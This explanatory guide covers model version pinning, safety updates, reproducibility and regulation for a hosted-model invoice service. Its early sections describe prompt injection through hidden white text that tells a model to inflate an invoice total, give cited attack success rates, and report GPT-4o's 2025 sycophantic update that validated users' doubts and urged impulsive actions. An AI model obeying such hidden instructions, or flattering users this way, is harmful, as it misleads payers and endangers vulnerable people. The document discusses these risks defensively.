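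The invoice service is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document or web page. A dishonest supplier could use white text on a white background, which a person looking at the invoice wouldn't notice, to tell the model to report a total of 9,000 euros instead of 900.

Providers now publish figures on prompt injection by model version. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, gives prompt injection attacks in coding tasks a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses and had 200 tries at each scenario.

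Suppose that hidden instructions in invoices worked 2% of the time on an old model and 0.4% on a new one. If two invoices a day contained such instructions, the old model would follow about 15 of them a year and the new one about three. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the service would still need a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as comparing each total with the purchase order.

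Success rates also depend heavily on where the model works. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, the results were very different:

| Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| By the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
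| By the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would pass 78.6% after only eight:

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 79%

The actual figure after 200 attempts was no higher, which suggests that some attacks almost never work and others work quickly. The zero in the coding environment doesn't show that Opus 4.6 resists injection better than Opus 4.8, because the two figures come from different reports and probably from different attacks. Neither figure comes from a test of reading invoices, so the builder has to run that test separately.

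Newer models aren't safer on every measure. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports. But in coding and computer use tests without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled questions about tracking and surveillance worse.

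Upgrading the invoice service involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably, but also wrongly refuses more legitimate ones. This is probably a good trade-off for a service that reads invoices. If Sonnet 5.5 refused five invoices a day, somebody could type them in by hand, but a wrong payment caused by a hidden instruction might go unnoticed. Darcy's users were harmed by the refusal itself, so a builder of such an application could reasonably stay on the old model for longer.

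### An update that was itself the fault

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

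By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

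OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. It didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that ChatGPT used its own custom version of GPT-4o, which had received five major updates since launch. The April update couldn't affect developers who called the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, which was then five months old. A program that calls `chat-latest` does receive such updates, because that name follows ChatGPT's model.

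But the protection depends on what the snapshot contains. If OpenAI had published the April version under a dated name, any developer who pinned it would have kept the sycophantic model after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

Staged rollouts can also fail in cases like this. A builder who sent 5% of conversations to the April version and compared user ratings would probably have moved everyone to it, as OpenAI did. A mental health or coaching application therefore needs fixed test conversations in which the right answer is one the user won't like.

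### Why old models seldom get their own fixes

A builder might reasonably ask the provider to repair one fault in an old snapshot and leave the rest alone, as is often done with ordinary software. Repairing a language model through training changes its weights, which makes it a different model. Anthropic would give that model a new identifier, so a customer who pinned the old one would not receive the repair.

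It is also hard to keep the repair small. OpenAI says that each ChatGPT update involves new training and often combines many minor adjustments, and that it then has to evaluate the combined model. The April update shows why that evaluation is necessary. Repeating this work for every old snapshot would be expensive, and most of them will be retired within two years anyway.

Providers therefore tend to make urgent fixes outside the weights. Anthropic largely dealt with some safety weaknesses in Mythos 5 by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat application, and left fixing them in training to future models. Safety instructions in the same system prompt again improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

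A developer who calls the API directly doesn't get those instructions, so the same model may behave less safely through the API than in the provider's app. Anyone who builds a public chat service on such a model should write and test their own instructions.

If a provider can't fix a model with external measures such as filters, it may withdraw the model. OpenAI's safety exception and Microsoft's security exception allow them to do this early, and OpenAI sets no minimum notice when it does. These policies cover only withdrawals, so they don't require a provider to notify customers when it tightens a filter.

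### Should customers be able to delay a safety change?

Customers have a strong case for some delay. They have tested their application with the old behaviour, and they know things about its users that a general filter can't account for. The team behind the survivors' application had its own safety layer, which users could turn off. Delay also limits the damage from a faulty update. If OpenAI had moved API customers to the April version of GPT-4o along with ChatGPT's users, therapists' and teachers' applications might have become sycophantic over the same weekend.

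The main argument against delaying a safety update is that other people may bear the risk. Anthropic added Fable's cybersecurity safeguards because misuse of the model could cause serious damage, and an attacker who could postpone a new filter would do so. Providers may also face legal pressure to act. In April 2026 Google changed its Gemini app to keep a link to crisis hotlines visible and to avoid "confirming false beliefs". Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026) notes that this came a month after the family of a man who had died by suicide sued the company. Those changes affected Google's own app, but a provider facing such a lawsuit would find it hard to justify leaving business customers on the earlier behaviour for months.

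A practical objection to an optional delay is that many customers would probably not start testing until it ran out. Most of the developers in Kim's study replaced retired models only after the shutdown date.

The better arguments for and against letting customers postpone safety updates concern different kinds of change. A provider can let customers postpone a change in how the model talks to their own users, perhaps for 30 days, since they can judge the effect and are responsible for it. Filters meant to stop attacks on outsiders should take effect at once, with verified access for people who do legitimate work in the field. The provider could still run a new filter for a week or two in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked, while the old filter stayed in force. Customers could then see in advance which of their requests would be wrongly refused. Attackers could use the same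 reports to learn how to avoid the filter, so it would be safer to show them only to verified customers.

A change in a model's refusals about suicide or sexual violence is hard to place in either group, because the same application may help one user and harm another. For such changes, a short delay and a named contact at the provider would help more than a fixed rule.

### A procedure for the invoice service

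The builder should keep two sets of test invoices for safety changes, separate from the 300 in the acceptance test. The first contains 40 legitimate invoices that might set off a filter, such as bills for laboratory reagents, pesticides, prescription drugs and penetration tests. The second contains 40 ordinary invoices to which the builder has added hidden instructions. In both sets, the model passes if it returns the fields that a person would read on the page.

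The service should run the first set every day. If a new filter refuses 5% of invoices of this kind, the chance that at least one of the 40 is affected is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If the filter always treats the same invoice the same way, rerunning the same 40 invoices tomorrow won't reveal anything that today's run didn't. The builder should therefore replace a few of them each week with recent ones.

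The program should treat a refusal as a separate result and never as an empty invoice. It can send the invoice once to a fallback model and, if that fails too, to a person. The fallback should come from another provider, because one provider may apply a new filter to several of its models at once. The program shouldn't keep rewording a refused request until it gets through. If a provider's checks depend on the account's recent activity, as some of OpenAI's do, repeated attempts might lead to more refusals.

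The builder also needs to decide in advance who can approve an urgent change. Otherwise, a safety notice that arrives on a Friday evening may wait until Monday, or an engineer may send payments through an untested model because nobody else was available.

| Situation | First step | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A new filter refuses legitimate invoices | Send them to the fallback or to a person | Engineer on duty |
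| A new model turns out to be faulty | Return to the previous snapshot | Engineer on duty |
| An attack works on the pinned model | Stop automatic payments and look for affected invoices | Engineer on duty, who then tells the head of finance |
| The provider withdraws the model within days | Run the short test below, then switch | Owner of the service and head of finance |

For the short test, the builder can reuse the acceptance test's 100 invoices for totals and 80 for dates, add the 80 safety invoices, and run each invoice three times. Processing and checking the 780 replies should take less than a day. Three runs can reveal a broken format or a serious decline but not a small one, so a person should approve all large payments until the new model has passed the full test. The owner should also write down when that test is due, or the emergency arrangement may become permanent.

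Finally, the builder should report wrong refusals to the provider. The report should include the time, the request ID, the model identifier, the host, the refusal code and a redacted copy of the invoice. It should also include the number of similar invoices the service refused before and after the change, since a jump from 0 to 8 out of 40 is harder to dismiss than one example. A report may not bring a quick fix, so the builder should leave the fallback in place until the daily tests pass again. The survivors' application team said it had escalated its problem through every channel and offered Google redacted examples.

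## Keeping records so that results can be reproduced and audited

Suppose a supplier complains in March 2028 that the invoice service paid a bill late two years earlier because the model had returned the delivery date instead of the issue date. By then the provider will probably have retired the model, and how much the builder can find out will depend mostly on what the service saved when it processed the bill.

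Someone investigating the complaint might want three different things:

| Aim | What pinning contributes | After the snapshot retires |
|---|---|---|
| Get the same output again | Keeps the weights fixed, though replies can still vary | No longer possible, unless another host still offers the snapshot |
| Reach the same finding again, such as an error rate | Lets the builder repeat the test on the same model | Possible only with a different model |
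| Show what the service did | Makes the records easier to interpret | Still possible, for as long as the records exist |

Rerunning the model can't replace the saved reply. In the earlier example of an invoice with two dates, the model returned the delivery date about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1. If the builder could still call the model and ran the invoice 100 times, a dozen wrong dates would show that the error was possible, but not what the model returned on the day of the payment.

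### The same output and the same finding

A study's overall findings can be reproducible even when many of its individual outputs are not. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) describes two runs of a GPT model with identical prompts, settings and news articles. Of the 836 economic scenarios that both runs completed, only 54% had exactly the same growth shock, but the average growth rate was −2.635% in one run and −2.642% in the other.

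In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend treating each output as one draw from a distribution. They conclude that researchers generally can't reproduce outputs exactly through a proprietary API.

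In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had language models analyse data ten times under each of 48 combinations of model, prompting strategy and temperature. Runs with identical settings sometimes led to different conclusions.

Switching to another model adds a larger source of disagreement. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that different models gave to the same transcripts. The average correlation between two models was 0.52, and only about a third of the variation in a typical score came from the text. A researcher who replaces a retired model might therefore reach a different conclusion even if nobody made a mistake.

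Reproducing a result doesn't prove it is right, because a model can make the same error every time. If the model misread one supplier's date format on every invoice, the service could reproduce its results and still pay that supplier late. To catch such errors, somebody has to check a sample of the results against the original documents.

### How well published studies hold up

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published work that used commercial models. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked usable, and they could run only five of those.

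They repeated experiments from these five papers up to 30 times each, then checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. They couldn't fully reproduce any of the five. Two held up in part and three did not:

| Task in the original study | What the repeat found |
|---|---|
| Translating code | About 52% of translations from Python worked, compared with 79.9% in the paper |
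| Summarising code | None of the figures they could retest fell within the range |
| Writing search patterns (regular expressions) | 5 of 26 figures fell within the range |
| Finding security flaws | About two thirds of the figures fell within the range |
| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 figures fell within the range |

These results are weak evidence that models changed while their names stayed the same. In four of the five cases, the repeat used, or may have used, a different snapshot from the original study, usually because the original researchers hadn't recorded which one they used. The log-parsing study had specified its snapshot, and its results came closest to being fully reproduced. But one case isn't enough to show that specifying the snapshot was the reason, and log parsing may be a more predictable task.

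Retired models were an obstacle in five of the 18 packages, missing files in six, and problems with the versions of ordinary software libraries in six. Cost was a smaller problem, as the repeat runs for all five studies came to about $590. Half of the packages that had earned a "reusable" badge from the conferences no longer met its requirements a year later. A builder who stores a test for future auditors should therefore try running it on a clean machine every year or so.

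One of the retired models was `code-davinci-002`, from OpenAI's Codex family for writing code. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex. After researchers objected, it kept the models available through a research access programme, but they eventually became unavailable there too.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives a Codex study as an example of fairly good reporting. The researchers reported the model, the temperature of 0.7 and the limit of 256 tokens. Readers can still see how they used the model, but can't run the experiment again.

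### What seeds and fingerprints promise

Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws used to choose tokens. The same seed should produce the same text if the model's scores are also the same. On a hosted model, the scores often vary because of the rounding differences described earlier.

For example, the model might give the issue date a probability of 0.8808, and the seed might produce a draw of 0.8800. The software chooses the issue date because the draw is below the probability. If rounding lowers the probability to 0.8797 the next time, the software chooses the delivery date from the same draw.

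Microsoft's *reproducible output* describes the seed as a preview feature that offers only "best effort" repeatability. It says responses are generally less repeatable when the request sets a higher limit on output length. The response can also include a system fingerprint, a short code for the configuration of the provider's systems, so the builder can see from a new fingerprint that something behind the API has changed.

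Hosted services still accepted seeds in 2026, but measurements suggest that seeds do little to make outputs reproducible. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had models play a cooperation game through a service that accepted a seed but didn't return identical text for it. Ten repeats of the same game produced an average of 5.5 different sets of moves at a temperature of 0, compared with 6.6 at 0.7. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments with fixed seeds and a temperature of 0. Models behind APIs reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for locally run models.

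OpenAI introduced seeds and fingerprints in its Chat Completions interface in 2023. *Create chat completion* now recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, and warns that the supported settings may depend on the model. Before migrating, a builder who relies on seeds or fingerprints should check that both the interface and the model still support them.

Neither a seed nor a fingerprint can bring back a retired model. A seed works only while the model is still running, and a fingerprint is only a label. Baltes and colleagues point out that fingerprints change often and that users can't return to an earlier one. Abraham and Bucknall similarly distinguish settings that reduce variation within a snapshot from a true replay, which requires the provider to keep that snapshot available.

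### What to record for every request

Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers who last revised their guidelines in June 2026, treat the exact model, the date and any settings the researcher chose as the minimum. They also recommend recording the default settings, because providers can change them, and keeping full logs of prompts and replies. For the invoice service, a useful record would contain:

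| What to save | Why it may matter later |
|---|---|
| Requested and returned model identifiers | A difference can reveal a redirect |
| Host, region and account | Filters and numerical precision can differ |
| API version and version of the provider's toolkit | Either can change defaults or the form of the reply |
| Date and time in UTC, and the request ID | The builder can compare them with changelogs and incident reports |
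| Full prompt as sent, and the original invoice | A template may not show everything the model received |
| All parameters, with unknown defaults marked as unknown | An empty entry could mean "default" or "forgotten" |
| Raw response to every attempt, including the stop reason | The parser may have changed or discarded part of it |
| Version of the parsing and scoring code | The same reply can pass under one rule and fail under another |
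| Final fields and the payment they led to | The record has to connect the reply to its consequences |

*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) contains a compact record of this kind. For each of six models, it lists the requested and returned identifiers, the host and the extra settings. It also gives the three-minute period in which all the calls took place.

The same record shows that a returned identifier doesn't always reveal which snapshot answered. When the researchers requested the alias `mistral-large-latest`, the response gave the same alias as the model's name. If the invoice service uses an alias for its weekly tests, the builder should also save the provider's list of models and its changelog on the day of each test.

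The prompt needs particular care because other software may add to it. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines dates that appear in system prompts without the user's knowledge and can change a model's output. In its experiments, holding the date fixed made the model return identical outputs across runs. A hidden date might influence whether the model reads "03/04/2026" on an invoice as 3 April or 4 March. The service should therefore log the prompt as it leaves its own machines, although this won't include anything the provider adds afterwards.

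The text takes little space to store. At about four bytes per token, the service's 10,000 daily invoices and replies take up roughly 86 megabytes a day, or 31 gigabytes a year. Scans would need more space. For an agent, Baltes and colleagues also recommend recording each tool call in order, with its inputs and results, because the final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it.

Privacy is a bigger problem, since invoices can contain names, addresses and bank details. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reports on disasters, offers a partial solution. The researchers published the model ID, the time of each call and hashes of the request and the output, rather than the text of the 264 outputs. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a document is the original, but can't recover a lost document from it. The service could keep the texts in restricted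 storage and the hashes in a separate log that its engineers can't edit.

### What an archive of responses can answer

With saved responses, a builder can change the scoring rules without calling the model again. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) shows how much difference changing the rules can make. Gun had four models look for economic shocks, such as a financial crisis or a pandemic, in 15,600 annual reports by US companies, then kept the responses fixed and changed the rules for turning them into data.

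One model flagged 34% of reports for a current or past shock under the narrowest rules, which counted only named events in the section on risks. It flagged 89% under the broadest rules, which added two more sections and a general "other" label. The flagged companies were about 3 percentage points less likely than others to show signs of trouble with their loan terms under the narrow rules, and about 5 points more likely under the broad ones. Of the four models, this one's results changed the most. The direction of the relationship reversed for all four, but the change was statistically detectable for only two.

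Another researcher would have needed the scoring rules, as well as the model's identity and the prompt, to explain these results. With the archive, they could also test different scoring rules. Xu and Wu released their full set of responses for the same reason.

Gun's archive, however, omitted some responses. When a response failed a check, the program queried the model again, collecting up to 15 responses, and kept only the last one, even though an earlier one could contain a usable part. An audit of the same program found that its cleaning step had changed 22% of the sampled quotations from one model and about 60% from another. The invoice service should save every response before cleaning or parsing it.

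An archive of replies covers only the questions the model was asked. Suppose the company decides that invoices without a tax amount should have gone to a person for review. The builder can apply that rule to two years of saved replies in an afternoon. But if the company wants to know which invoices mentioned a purchase order number, the replies won't help, because the prompt never asked for one. The builder would have to send the original invoices to a model that is still available and label the answers as new results from that model.

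*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) shows the difference between repeating an analysis of saved responses and generating new ones. The researchers asked models to write 320 programs and tested them in two stages, running every program twice in each stage, in opposite orders. All 640 pairs of results matched exactly, so anyone with the saved responses can repeat the analysis. But some of the programs came from the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. After that, other researchers can still check the conclusions, but they can't get new programs from the same snapshot through OpenAI's API.

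### Access after retirement

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It preserves the weights of retired models but hasn't said when customers might be able to call them again, so an auditor with a deadline can't rely on them. Even if Anthropic restored a model, its filters and serving stack might differ from those used in 2026.

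Another host may keep the model available for longer. Cohere retired the March 2024 version of its Command R model from its own API on 15 September 2025, according to Abraham and Bucknall, while Amazon Bedrock kept serving it until 19 August 2026. A researcher could have used those 11 months to finish a study. OpenAI's dedicated capacity, mentioned earlier, might serve the same purpose for a company that can negotiate and afford it. The agreement should specify the exact snapshot and how long OpenAI will keep it running.

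In the final weeks before the old model's retirement date, the builder could also run the service's 300 acceptance-test invoices through it ten more times and save all 3,000 replies. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices, this would cost about $25. The company would then have a last set of results to compare with later models, even if a question about the old one doesn't come up until 2028.

Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open-weight model in any study of a commercial model, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose combining several. If a finding appears with both the hosted and the open model, other people can still check the open model's result after the hosted one is no longer available. Half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined had no such comparison. For a downloaded model, the record should include the exact version, the precision and a checksum.

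The invoice builder could use an open-weight model as a control. Suppose a new hosted model does worse than its predecessor on the 300 invoices. If the open-weight model's score has fallen by a similar amount since the last test, somebody has probably changed the invoices, the correct answers or the scoring code. If its score is the same, the new hosted model is the more likely cause. The builder can't use the open-weight model to explain an individual payment, though, because that model would have made different mistakes from the hosted one.

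### What regulated companies have to show

In some industries, a company must also satisfy a regulator when it changes a model. The invoice service probably faces only ordinary accounting rules, but similar software in a hospital, a bank or a recruitment office could face much stricter ones.

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows for these plans. Under FDA guidance, a plan for a device that uses AI should include a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the authorised plan, the company doesn't need a new submission for it.

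A plan to adopt whatever model the provider recommends would probably be too vague, because the company has to describe specific changes and how it will verify them. An alias would also be hard to fit into such a plan, since the device could change before anyone had tested it. A pinned snapshot avoids that problem until the provider retires it.

If the replacement falls outside the plan, the company may need a new submission. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type, a 510(k), within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. That review period alone is longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic guarantees. A device maker would need to start long before the provider announces a retirement, or obtain a longer commitment in its contract.

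In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. Banks were to obtain evidence of the vendor's testing, check that the product suited their purposes and keep monitoring its results. They also needed a plan in case the vendor's model became unavailable.

Supervisors can revise this kind of guidance, so a bank should check which version now applies and whether it covers generative AI. A validation report for one model snapshot is poor evidence about its replacement. A bank that uses a hosted model to summarise loan applications would want to keep test results for the old and new models, a record of who approved the switch and proof that its fallback works.

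Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, this term covers a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also covers a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Software that sorts job applications is on the Act's high-risk list. Once those rules apply, a company that replaces the hosted model inside such software would want to show that it had planned for the replacement or that the system still meets the requirements. Its test results from before and after the switch would be the main evidence. The Act requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a complaint like the supplier's, which arrived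 after two years.

It is hard to tell when a new model has changed the system enough to matter. Abraham and Bucknall criticise current rules for using terms such as "material change" without tying them to measurable behaviour. They propose a full re-evaluation after a large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, and a documentation update after smaller drift. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

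A company can write down its own thresholds before it tests a replacement, without waiting for regulators to settle this. For the recruitment software, it might require a full review if the share of qualified applicants who pass the first round changes by more than two percentage points for any group. The record should include the date the company set the threshold, because an auditor would have good reason to doubt one chosen after the company saw the results.

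## Setting an update policy from experience with software dependencies

Developers had to choose between pinning and updating long before hosted models existed. A typical program uses dozens of libraries, and a new version of any of them may bring a security fix, a new fault or both. Researchers have measured how developers handle these updates and how often the updates break something. Their results can help the builder of the invoice service write an update policy, although some common practices require a copy of the code.

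### Version numbers that promise compatibility

Many libraries follow semantic versioning, a convention in which a version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts, called major, minor and patch. The library's author raises the major number for a change that may break existing programs, the minor number for a new feature and the patch number for a bug fix. If authors keep to the convention, a developer can move from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 without changing any code, but may have to change code to move to 3.0.0.

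Library authors don't always keep this promise. For *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications* (2024), Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues took 8,086 Java projects whose tests all passed, updated their outdated libraries to the latest stable versions and reran the tests. Of the 30,548 updates, 2.30% (about 700) made a test fail. Minor releases accounted for 48% of the breaking changes and patch releases for 18%, so about two thirds came in releases that were supposed to be compatible. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show whether a minor update is riskier than a major one.

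The true failure rate is probably higher than 2.30%, because the researchers could count only the failures that a project's own tests detected. They also had to exclude the 43% of candidate projects that had no tests. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) cites an analysis of 262 Java projects in which tests detected only 47% of the faults in libraries. If that rate applied here, about 5% of the updates would have broken something.

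*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that minor and patch releases routinely break programs, which leads developers to delay upgrades. It also found that tools are good at detecting changes to a library's interface, such as a renamed function, but much worse at detecting changes in what a function does.

Providers don't promise that the numbers in model names indicate compatibility, even though they look like software version numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol was numbered as a minor update to GPT-5.5, but its formatting changed enough to lower its score on a test of following instructions.

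### Lockfiles and outdated libraries

A developer can avoid surprises by pinning each library to an exact version. But libraries use other libraries, whose versions the developer doesn't choose. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that the median GitHub project in its sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones.

They wanted to know whether pinning only the direct dependencies protects a project against supply-chain attacks, in which somebody hides malicious code in a new release of a library. They took 10,000 packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript libraries, and 10,000 GitHub projects. For each one, they worked out which versions npm would have installed on five dates over 12 months, first with the project's own settings and then with every direct dependency pinned. These are the averages:

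| Per project | Own settings | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies that could update automatically | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning barely reduced the number of dependencies through which a malicious update could arrive, and it left more known vulnerabilities in place. Its effect also depended on the size of the project. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of automatically updating dependencies by:

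−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(total dependencies)

With 50 dependencies, this means about 17% fewer can update automatically, and with 1,000, about 6% more can. The decrease becomes an increase at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

Pinning a shared library can add dependencies that can update. Where possible, npm installs one version of the library that works for every package that uses it. If the project pins an old version, npm may have to install a second copy for the other packages, and that copy may bring in further dependencies that aren't pinned.

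The paper's title overstates the case against pinning. The simulation assumed that developers left their pins unchanged for a year, and most other package managers don't install several versions side by side. He and colleagues themselves recommend that applications use a lockfile, which also pins indirect dependencies. About 44% of the GitHub projects had saved one with their code.

Pinning a model identifier is more like pinning direct dependencies than using a lockfile, because the provider can still change the filters, router and serving stack. But the figure of 498 has no equivalent for models, because it results from how npm resolves conflicts.

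Once developers have pinned a version, they often leave it alone. *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2017) followed library use in 4,659 Java projects. Across 2,736 library versions, the number of systems still using a version at the end of the study averaged 81.5% of its peak. For one old version of log4j, a logging library, it was 98%.

According to the paper's summary, 81.5% of systems kept outdated dependencies, but that is a different claim, since a system may use hundreds of libraries and update only some of them. The average also includes 596 versions that had lost no users, some of which may have reached their peak only recently. The researchers then wrote to developers whose projects still used libraries with known security flaws. Of the 16 who replied, 69% said they hadn't known about the flaw. That sample is too small for a reliable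 percentage, but it suggests announcing a fix isn't enough.

Developers who call hosted models also tend to update late, as Kim found, even though a retired model, unlike an outdated library, stops working.

### Update requests and waiting periods

Tools such as Dependabot try to solve this problem by proposing updates automatically. When a library has a new version, the tool prepares the change to the project's code and runs the tests, and a developer can then accept the change or let the tool accept it. These proposals help only if people act on them. Chen, Bi and colleagues note that many developers are reluctant to accept upgrades they haven't checked, and He and colleagues warn that frequent notifications wear developers out.

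Some teams also wait a week or two before adopting a release, hoping other users will find any faults first. There is little evidence for any particular wait. In a 2020 study cited by He and colleagues, malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be reported and removed. A few obscure packages that stayed up for years could account for much of that average, so a short wait might still be enough for users to discover attacks on popular libraries, though clearly not every attack.

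### An update that could not wait

Waiting periods need exceptions for emergencies such as the one in October 2026 that affected PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites. Two flaws allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several of the underlying bugs in 2024, but PHP's developers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team used AI to help develop working attacks.

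| Date in October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17th | Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20th | A security firm's decoy servers received a suspicious request, about 16 hours before the fix |
| 21st | PHP released the fixes, and security agencies told operators to install them or disconnect their systems |

The first entry comes from InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) and the second from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). The advice to disconnect comes from Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). A team that waited seven days before every update would have stayed exposed until 28 October. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out.

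The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes one successful attack, but Whittaker says the world largely escaped a wave of mass hacking. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The limited damage doesn't prove that it did, because the rush to install the fixes may have prevented more.

PHP's developers made the update easier by releasing it for four branches of the language at once, as versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. A company on 8.2 could install the fix without moving to 8.5. Applying a fix to an older version is called backporting, and it is routine for PHP. *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists same-day fixes for the same four branches.

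Users also know roughly how long this support will last. According to PHP.Watch, which tracks releases, version 8.5 will get bug and security fixes until 31 December 2027. Other organisations sometimes keep fixing a version after PHP's own developers stop. Debian's *CVE-2026-7262* shows that the Linux distributor backported the fix for another 2026 flaw to PHP 7.4.

### Which practices carry over to hosted models

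| Practice | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an explicit version | Yes, if the provider offers snapshots | The weights stay fixed until retirement |
| Small, regular upgrades | Yes | The tests and code stay ready for the next retirement |
| Automated tests | Yes, with repeated runs | A correct model can still give varying replies |
| Automated update requests | Partly | A program can propose a new identifier and run the tests, but a person should approve it |
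| Waiting before adoption | Partly | Other customers may find general faults, but they don't test this service's invoices |
| Keeping a private copy | Only with open weights | Customers can't download the other models |
| Reading the changes | Mostly no | Release notes don't show how the weights changed |
| Backporting a fix | No | Customers can't alter the weights, and a provider's retrained model is a new model |

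Reading a library's changes helps because a breaking change affects only programs that use the changed part. *Breaking Bad?* (2021), a study of Java libraries, therefore checks whether each program uses the part that changed and, if so, whether that use would break. The builder can't do this for a model because it has no separate function for reading invoice dates, and training that improves how the model writes code might also change how it reads a delivery note.

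There is also no specification to check the model against. Chishti and colleagues point out that other online services have versions and service agreements, whereas a model's provider doesn't define the behaviour customers can expect. The builder has to define it in the acceptance test.

Tests for a model also need more preparation. In Jayasuriya's study, 59% of the failing tests stopped with a program error, which a test can detect even if nobody has written down the right answer. A model that confuses two dates returns valid JSON and no error, so somebody has to write down the correct date beforehand. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a tool called GILESI that records the inputs and outputs of every library call during a program's tests and compares them between versions. This method transfers well to models. The invoice service can send old invoices to both models and compare the outputs.

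Regular upgrades are useful for models mainly because they give the team a recent test and a working procedure when a retirement notice arrives. Keeping each upgrade small may help less than it does with a library, where a small step leaves fewer changes to search when something breaks, because even the smallest available model upgrade may be a complete retraining. In Xu and Wu's tests on graduate-level questions, skipping a version caused about as many reliable regressions as a single step did.

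A two-week wait is reasonable for most new models. It would have covered the three days OpenAI took to fix an image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A wait of several months could use up much of the time a model is available, since Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash 56 days after releasing it.

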